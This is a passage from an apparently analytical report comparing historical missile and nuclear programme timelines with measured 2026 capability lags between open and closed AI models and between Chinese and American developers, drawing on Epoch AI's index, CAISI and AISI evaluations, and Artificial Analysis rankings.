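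China's missiles, rather than its warheads, were on the critical path. According to *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (Laderman, Gough and colleagues, 2026), China needed about twenty years after its first nuclear test to master gas boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to get more power from a smaller bomb. This delay did little harm to its deterrent because the missiles that most needed small warheads, such as the DF-31, did not enter service until the 2000s.

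### Condor and the export controls

Argentina's Condor project shows that relying on foreign suppliers can get a missile program started quickly but leaves it vulnerable. NTI, an American non-proliferation organization, traces the project to 1979, when Argentina hired the German company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm through a Swiss group to build a missile with a range of 150 kilometers. After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, Argentina wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. The new design, Condor-2, was to carry 500 kilograms over 1,000 kilometers.

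Iraq agreed to pay more than three-quarters of the cost, over $3 billion, and Egypt acted as middleman. More than 150 West European engineers and twenty companies contributed. Argentina had a production plant by 1986 and had built five prototypes by 1990, but the Los Angeles Times article *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reports that the missile never flew.

The project ran into foreign pressure, technical faults and high costs at about the same time. The United States had pressed European companies to withdraw since the early 1980s, and in 1987 it and its allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a joint system of export controls. In 1988 American authorities arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist who later admitted illegally exporting carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt left the project in 1989. A trial with a dummy missile had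 revealed serious faults, and the guidance system still didn't work properly. NTI cites an estimate that finishing the missile alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion, when prices there were rising by 40 percent a month. The United States had also threatened to cut off credit to Argentina, and in 1990 President Carlos Menem told President George H. W. Bush that the program was over.

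The MTCR cannot have caused all of the delay. FAS's *Badr-2000 Project 395 Condor II* reports that by 1987 or early 1988 Iraq was already unhappy with the slow pace and suspected its partners of siphoning off money. The delay came partly from a lack of domestic technology and partly from having to buy abroad in secret. In 1989 Iraq tried to continue alone by dealing directly with the suppliers, and some equipment still arrived that year and the next. United Nations inspectors later judged that Iraq had not produced a complete missile or acquired any guidance technology for one.

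Iraq did much better with its Soviet-made Scuds, which it modified to fly farther and fired at Tehran in 1988. Kampani asks why a government that failed to build a bomb managed to produce missiles. Part of the reason is that the missiles that worked were modified imports. Iraq's attempt to design a new missile failed, as its bomb project did.

### North Korea's copies and tests

For many years, analysts believed that North Korea had obtained Scuds from Egypt around 1980, reverse-engineered them, and scaled up the design to make the longer-range Nodong. In October 2010, North Korea displayed the Musudan, which appeared to derive from a Soviet submarine missile. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* describes later work suggesting that even the Scuds and Nodongs relied on Russian supplies and technology. If so, reverse engineering explains less of North Korea's progress than analysts had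 thought.

The Musudan was unreliable despite its proven design. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016, and only one flight succeeded. It then switched to missiles with a different engine and flew its first ICBM in July 2017, fifteen months after the first Musudan failure. Between 1998 and 2009, it had launched only three long-range rockets, years apart, and all of them failed. Frequent testing let engineers find faults and abandon a poor design quickly. But spending and political priority probably rose along with the number of tests, and analysts disagree about whether the new engine came from abroad, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much time frequent testing saved.

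Laderman and colleagues compare North Korea's nuclear program with nine others on strategy, fissile material, warheads, and arsenal and delivery systems. Of the 36 comparisons, they rate ten as partial analogues and none as strong. Pakistan's program comes closest, with three partial analogues. They attribute a "late-mover advantage" to North Korea, which went from simple implosion bombs to a claimed hydrogen bomb in six tests.

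The advantage is clearer in the number of tests than in the number of years. North Korea took ten or eleven years from its first test to a claimed two-stage hydrogen bomb, longer than any of the five early nuclear states. Limited fissile material may explain part of the difference. North Korea also worked on small warheads for missiles early on, whereas China began with larger bombs. Laderman and colleagues think North Korea's arsenal is probably more varied, though much smaller, than the major nuclear powers' arsenals were at a similar stage.

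### What the Missile Technology Control Regime delayed

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement that began with seven countries and now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover missiles able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes one of the agreement's negotiators, who explained that a fairly simple nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms and that 300 kilometers is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where a nuclear war seemed likely.

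Besides Condor, Spector credits MTCR-based diplomacy with helping to end a Taiwanese satellite launcher that could have served as a missile, two Brazilian missile programs and a South African one, all between 1990 and 1994. It also hindered India's long-range rockets in the 1990s. According to Karp, roughly a dozen countries were considering ICBMs in the late 1980s, but only four were candidates by 2012.

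This is better evidence that countries gave up than that controls slowed those that carried on. Both writers also credit outside events, such as the end of the Cold War. Karp argues that technical difficulty was not why Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and others stopped, since several went on developing space launchers. The United States and its partners often offered something in return. Brazil, for example, joined the regime after winning American help for its space program.

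Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India (which joined in 2016) kept expanding their missile forces outside the regime. The Scud became the regime's hardest problem, since about a dozen countries already owned it in 1987 and the negotiators had given up on stopping it. The controls were also less effective against cruise missiles, whose technology overlaps with that of aircraft and drones. Karp cites the Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin, who argued that export controls could no longer stop Iran's domestic industry and that imports mainly sped it up.

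A report prepared for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited in the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, concluded that the regime had not achieved its core purpose. Spector judges the regime more favorably, giving weight to the programs that ended, but the critics are right that the remaining programs include those that worry governments most. Controls seem to have worked best against governments that depended on Western companies and had other uses for their money. SIPRI (2022), a Swedish peace research institute, found that missile technology had continued to spread and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made it harder for the regime's members to agree.

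### Forecasts that came too early

After the Soviet ICBM test of 1957, many American officials feared a "missile gap". In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that intelligence in 1961 showed four Soviet ICBMs, compared with about forty American ones. The forecasters had judged Soviet technical ability fairly well. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles, but it had chosen not to mass-produce its first model, which the forecasters had not expected.

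In 1995 an American intelligence estimate predicted that no new country would have a missile able to reach the mainland states for fifteen years. In 1998 a commission led by the former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could strike the United States with ballistic missiles within about five years of deciding to acquire them. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that no potentially hostile country except Russia and China could yet reach the mainland states. North Korea flew its first ICBM nineteen years after the commission's warning, and Iran has not flown one. The 1995 estimate was therefore right, but the commission's is hard to check because its five years started with a decision that outsiders might not detect.

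American projections also overestimated how quickly China's forces would grow. According to Kristensen's *Chinese Nuclear Modernization*, the CIA forecast in December 2001 that China would have 75 to 100 warheads deployed mainly against the United States by 2015. An assessment about a decade later put the number of missiles able to reach the United States at fewer than 50 and expected it to more than double by 2025, so the forecast had slipped by ten years. A submarine missile that the Pentagon had expected between 2007 and 2010 was also late. Kristensen concluded that such projections always tend to be too high and too early.

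That lesson did not hold for every later forecast. Laderman and colleagues report that China's arsenal stayed at 200 to 250 warheads until 2015, then grew to an estimated 600 by 2023. In 2012 Karp described a dispute over whether North Korea would deploy a mobile ICBM within five years. Skeptics pointed to its record of failed launches, but North Korea flew one from a mobile launcher in 2017.

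## Measured gaps between open and closed models and between China and the United States

Measuring how far one group of AI models trails another requires a common scale. Researchers have scores and release dates for hundreds of models, but no single test suits them all, because benchmarks that separated models in 2023 are too easy for models in 2026.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, borrows item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, its difficulty D and its slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

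1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty much better, but WeirdML gives some information about a wider range of models.

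The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all estimated together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or compute. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify, because a score near 0 or 100 percent gives little information about the model's level. Each model's index score has a 90 percent interval.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in tests by the research group METR. Old scores can shift as new results arrive. Between May and September 2026, the score of Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, fell from 151.60 to 151.00, and that of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro rose from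 159.35 to 161.71, though neither model had changed.

Epoch calculates the lag from the index as an average over the days in a period. For each day, it takes the best open model, finds the last date on which the best closed model was no better, and counts the days since then. Epoch's studies define "no better" differently, which can change the estimated lag by months.

### Epoch's estimates since 2024

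| Published | Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Open and closed | Up to 2024 | About a year | – |
| October 2025 | Open and closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 7 points |
| After December 2025 | Chinese and American | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | – |
| May 2026 | Open and closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |

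The 2024 study predates the index. Its figure of about a year fits the history of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. On Epoch's current scores, no open model passed GPT-4 until Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, sixteen months later.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was much shorter, at three months. An average that low is hard to reconcile with the long wait for a model to match GPT-4, which falls within the period covered, so the estimate probably depends heavily on the rule for judging two models equal.

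The next table shows how the lag changed, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. It follows yaroslavvb's strict rule, under which the closed model must have scored at least as high as the open one. Lags and gaps are as of the open model's release day.

| Open model | Released | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 128.97 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1.0 |
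| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.12 | o1-mini | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.72 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.11 | o3 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.02 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

DeepSeek-R1, the first major reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out 34 days after OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-V3, released 25 days before R1, had been 3.4 months and almost 10 points behind. The gap later widened, and by November 2025 the best new open model was again more than six months behind, since it had not quite matched o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

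Epoch's averages, unlike these figures, also include the weeks between releases.

For the comparison between countries, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023. The largest lag, fourteen months, ended when a Chinese model matched GPT-4 in May 2024. No Chinese model had passed o3 when Epoch did the study, but Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

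The measured lag was seven months for China and three months for open models over nearly the same period. Part of the difference comes from Llama 3.1-405B, an American open model that was briefly only a month behind the frontier. The studies also used different rules, so the difference may overstate how much better open models from elsewhere were than Chinese ones. Epoch considers the two gaps much alike, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

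The May 2026 study covers only five months, so it describes that spring rather than a long-run average. Epoch AI has found longer lags in some skills, such as six to seven months in cyber work, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies. It also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history into three eras rather than treating it as one continuous trend. They choose benchmarks for each era and measure how long open models took to match its first leading closed model. For reasoning, this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. For agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

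Three eras are few data points for a trend, and the gap measured in the last one depends on which closed model is the starting point. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. The paper measures from Opus 4.5 because most experts regard that model as the start of the era. The paper's broader description, in which a leader jumps ahead with a new method and the others then work out what it did and close most of the gap, fits Epoch's data well.

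### Kimi K2.6 as a worked example

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.60 the following month. The closed models of the previous summer and autumn scored slightly lower, with GPT-5 at 150.00 and GPT-5 Pro at 150.21. The first closed model to score above 151.60 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was released 153 days later, which puts it five months behind.

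The 90 percent interval for Kimi K2.6's score ran from 148.44 to 159.28. If the true score was at the bottom of that range, Kimi K2.6 was 256 days, or 8.4 months, behind GPT-5, which had reached that level on 7 August 2025. If it was at the top, Kimi K2.6 would have been the best public model for three days, until GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35.

That range overstates the uncertainty in the lag. The interval describes one model, but a lag depends on two, and errors in their scores tend to be correlated. If a benchmark overstates Kimi K2.6's ability, it may also overstate that of Gemini 3 Pro, whose interval also stretched much further up than down. Epoch therefore uses a paired bootstrap, which resamples its whole collection of benchmark scores many times, refits the index each time, and compares the two models within each refit.

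By September, Epoch had narrowed the interval for Kimi K2.6's score to between 149.37 and 152.57. The lower end still gives a lag of 8.4 months. The upper end gives five months, the same as the central estimate, because Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier from about 150 to 153 in one day, and every score between those levels gives the same lag.

### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch's May study put the average gap at 8 points and the average lag at four months. At its long-run pace of 14 points a year, however, the frontier needs about seven months to gain 8 points.

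Most of the difference comes from how the study defined catching up. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of bootstrap samples, which can happen even when the open model's best estimate is clearly lower. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

A single extra match can greatly change the measured lag. If Kimi K2.6 had passed the 5 percent test against both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, the next model to lead, Epoch would have counted from 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead. The lag on release day would then have been 74 days instead of 153, but the gap in points would have been the same.

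The rest of the difference, roughly a month, arises because the frontier advances in jumps that average 14 points a year, and a follower's score usually falls partway through a jump. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April with a lead of 7.75 points over Kimi K2.6. That lead equals 6.6 months at the long-run pace, but the actual lag was 5.1 months. When Gemini 3 Pro was released, it scored 1.85 points higher than Kimi K2.6 later would, so that part of the gap opened at once. The frontier gained the other 5.9 points in 5.1 months, almost exactly the usual pace.

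Because releases are staggered, the gap in points can also jump while the lag in time barely changes. The release of GPT-5.5 Pro immediately widened the gap from 6.1 to 7.75 points, but the lag was only three days longer than when Kimi K2.6 was released.

Because the frontier advances unevenly, a model's lag in months can be shorter or longer than its gap in points suggests. DeepSeek-V3 was 9.6 points behind in December 2024, a gap the frontier would normally take eight months to cover, but its lag was only 3.4 months because o1 had added 6 points nine days earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking was only 4.2 points behind in November 2025, or less than four months at the usual pace, but its lag was 6.7 months because the frontier had gained little since April. Averaging over several years should reduce these differences, but a five-month window is too short for that.

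These distortions may be getting smaller. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with 213 days in the first of the three eras they study. More frequent releases usually mean smaller improvements between models. Narrowly missing one model's score now adds less than two months to a follower's measured lag, when it once might have added seven.

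### Kimi K3 and the latest readings

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Until then, American officials and companies had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought the gap had narrowed to something like a few weeks, according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026).

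Whether Fedasiuk is right depends on the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 scored 57 on it, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Only GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59, and Claude Fable 5, at 60, scored higher. Fable 5, the older of those two, came out on 9 June, so the lag was 37 days.

On Epoch's index, the first closed model to match Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lag was 4.4 months. The ends of Kimi K3's interval on the index give lags of 2.8 and 7.1 months. The day before Kimi K3 launched, the best open model, GLM-5.2, was almost eight months behind, so Kimi K3 cut the lag nearly in half.

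Part of that drop may have been a return to trend. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that a preliminary index score for Kimi K3 fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and doubted that the model performed as well in practice as on benchmarks. Its strengths were also uneven. The Decoder reports that it ranked first in web design by human preference, but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

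The Artificial Analysis index has given a different gap almost every time since the spring.

| Date (2026) | Best open model | Its score | Gap to best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | 6 |
| June | GLM-5.2 | 51 | 9 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 57 | 3 |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 to 47 | 11 to 12 |

These rows do not form a single series because Artificial Analysis revises its index. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, but 44 when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with Kimi K3 in July. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 57, so its own lower score almost certainly reflects a harder index. The wider gap may come partly from the new scale and partly from the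 stronger closed models released in the autumn.

The June snapshot by yaroslavvb avoids this problem by scoring all models with the same version of the index. Of 324 open models, 23 set a new record for open models when they came out. Their lags peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and have since fallen to 2 to 3.5 months. The smallest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

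On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3 was only 3.4 months behind, so the high starting point of that decline is doubtful. yaroslavvb warns that the version used relies on today's hard benchmarks, so it gives 2023 models very low scores and ranks them unreliably. This affects the short lags of 2026 less, but those were measured on the release day of models that had just set a record.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is too recent to appear in Epoch's September data. Its 64-day lag on Raschka's index is shorter than Kimi K3's lag on Epoch's index, but the two figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the lag shrank between July and November.

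### Why open and closed do not mean rival and leader

The gap between open and closed models approximates the gap between China and the United States when the best open models are Chinese. In 2026 most of them were, so the two gaps were similar. In July 2024 the best open model was Meta's, so the gap between open and closed models was between two American companies.

Some Chinese models are closed. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through a service, and Alibaba has usually kept its Max models closed. Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scored 153.55 on Epoch's index, compared with 151.00 for the best open model. Under the strict rule, China was then 5.2 months behind and open models were 6.0 months behind.

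Some closed models also trail the frontier. Meta, which used to publish its best models' weights, released its closed Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, one day after the Chinese company Z.ai released its open GLM-5.1. Each was about 4.6 months behind the first closed model at its level. A study of open models would include GLM-5.1 but not Muse Spark, although both companies were rivals trying to catch up.

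The clearest evidence that openness is a choice comes from companies that release both open and closed models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. It scored 140.69, a level that OpenAI's o1 had passed 7.6 months earlier. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 142.40 in April 2026, when the company's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro had 154.61. Neither open model was the best its maker could build, since both companies kept their stronger models for paying customers.

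Chinese developers have had different commercial reasons for releasing open models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones that they can adapt. A newcomer with fewer customers may gain more from wide adoption than it loses by giving its model away. If Moonshot or DeepSeek sold only access, the measured lag of open models behind closed ones would jump, even though Chinese capabilities had not changed.

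Companies may publish a model's weights some time after launching it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind at launch and 64 days behind when anyone could download it. The 52-day gap is the better measure of how far Moonshot trailed Anthropic, while the 64-day gap better measures how long defenders had before the capability was freely available.

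Closed developers also hold their models back, usually for longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February. A four-month lag between public models could therefore mean a longer lag between laboratories, unless the followers wait just as long before releasing theirs.

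## Why estimates of the same AI gap disagree

The measured lag also depends on which tests researchers use, even for the same model. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. Published estimates of its lag behind the closed frontier range from two to eight months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, calculated both the shortest and the longest lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

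| Evidence | Comparable closed model | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in DeepSeek's report | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index, in yaroslavvb's snapshot | – | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

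### Turning test results into a lag

Like Epoch AI's index, CAISI's method comes from item response theory, but it works with single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Epoch's formula also has a slope for each benchmark, which CAISI left out because the simpler formula predicts results well. CAISI estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with each field weighted equally.

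CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 Pro equals 2.65 in the formula's units. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving it and GPT-5.5 has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.65)), or 93 percent. The next table also gives the chances for an easier and a harder task.

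| Task difficulty | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 800 | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 1,200 | 9% | 24% | 59% |

The three models look almost equal on the easy task and far apart on the hard one. A benchmark that the leading models have nearly solved will therefore make a follower look close to them, even if the follower's developer has done nothing to inflate its score.

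V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of ±28 points. If GPT-5 stood at about 800 in August 2025, the frontier gained roughly 200 points in the six months before Opus 4.6 came out, so 28 points is less than a month of progress at that rate. Random error in the score is much too small to explain estimates that range from two to eight months.

### V4 Pro on held-out tests

Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran on V4 Pro were held out. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation calls "semi-private" because a few outside organizations may have seen them.

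| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the science and mathematics tests, but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on both held-out tests. The two software benchmarks offer the closest comparison, since they test related skills. Opus 4.6 led by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is held out. Some of that difference could arise because scores on the public test are higher and so closer together. Comparing odds instead of percentages allows for this, and the gap is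 still wider on PortBench. Opus 4.6's odds of success were 1.3 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.9 times on PortBench.

The tests on which V4 Pro did badly differ from the rest in more than secrecy. V4 Pro also trailed on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek had not included that test in its report, so the company may have worked less on cyber skills.

CAISI's result is open to two objections. First, it comes from a government judging a rival country's product. NIST's 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that DeepSeek's earlier models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of possible risks to US national security. Second, outsiders cannot check PortBench because its tasks are secret.

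CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. Such a commitment would prevent it from dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but not from choosing kinds of tasks that suit American models. The choice of tasks matters because fields are weighted equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine benchmarks, so it could count for as much as the three mathematics contests together.

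Other details make deliberate bias less likely. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

### Leaked questions and training for the test

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability through contamination, where a test's questions and answers end up in the model's training data. Suppose a trailing model can solve 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions without having seen them. If 20 of the questions have leaked, the model may get all 20 right instead of the 12 it would otherwise have solved, which raises its score to 68. If the best closed models gain 2 points a month on that benchmark, the leak makes the trailing model look four months closer to them.

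Developers can also raise scores without a leak. They can train a model on many tasks of the same kind as the test, or try many small changes and keep those that improve the score. The model may then do well on the benchmark but worse on real work that differs from it. Epoch AI (2026) thinks open-model developers plausibly do this more aggressively than closed-model developers, and gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. Keeping the questions secret prevents memorization, but a developer can still guess what kind of questions to prepare for.

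A 2026 analysis compared how far open models trailed closed ones on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, to measure the effect of keeping a benchmark secret. It divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

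The researchers also found that the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since, on both public and private tests. In yaroslavvb's snapshot, the lag shrank over the same period, but that snapshot ranks older models unreliably, so the 17 benchmarks are probably a better guide to the early part of the trend.

The private figure could still be too high. All three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis were private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of subject. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower a model's score unnoticed. Some closed developers may also have had an advantage on private tests. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, and testing a closed model on the ARC puzzles sends them to its developer's servers.

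Artificial Analysis changed its index in autumn 2026 to better reflect everyday use, and now keeps many of the tests secret. According to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or the old tests had leaked. Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models and co-founder of the research company Trillium Labs, said the old ranking had rated them too highly.

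But the nine extra points can't be read as a measure of leakage, because the new index differs in more than secrecy. American models lead by the most on complex scientific tasks. As with CAISI's formula, harder tasks spread models further apart even when no questions have leaked.

Percentages are even more sensitive to the scale. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between leading Chinese and American models at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. On Artificial Analysis's new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 21 percent below Opus 5.5. Neither percentage measures how many months behind the Chinese models were.

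### A developer's claim about GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was two months old, so the claim implied that Z.ai was less than two months behind Anthropic in coding.

GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 44 percent for V4 Pro and 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, however, it beat V4 Pro by about 2 points. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding at the time, but rated its overall ability as level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

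That overall lag of six months is two months shorter than the one CAISI found for V4 Pro, but the July assessment used 15 benchmarks instead of 16. It added ExploitBench, a cyber test, and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done poorly. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the change in benchmarks.

Estimates also depend on how testers run a model. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and the amount of text a model may process.

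### Lags in different skills

A single overall lag is an average across skills, and followers are much further behind the leader in some skills than in others. The table shows recent estimates for open models.

| Skill | Evaluator | Date (2026) | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
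| Cyber, several benchmarks | CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cyber, several benchmarks | Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September | Best open models | About 7 months |

AISI's short tasks test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 of them. The long test, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, an older model. This suggests open models fall further behind when they have to plan and carry out a long series of actions. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence, though, because it has far fewer long tests than short ones. It also believes its setup slightly underestimated what the open models could do. For open models released between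 January and September 2025, its internal tests had found a longer lag of 6 to 10 months.

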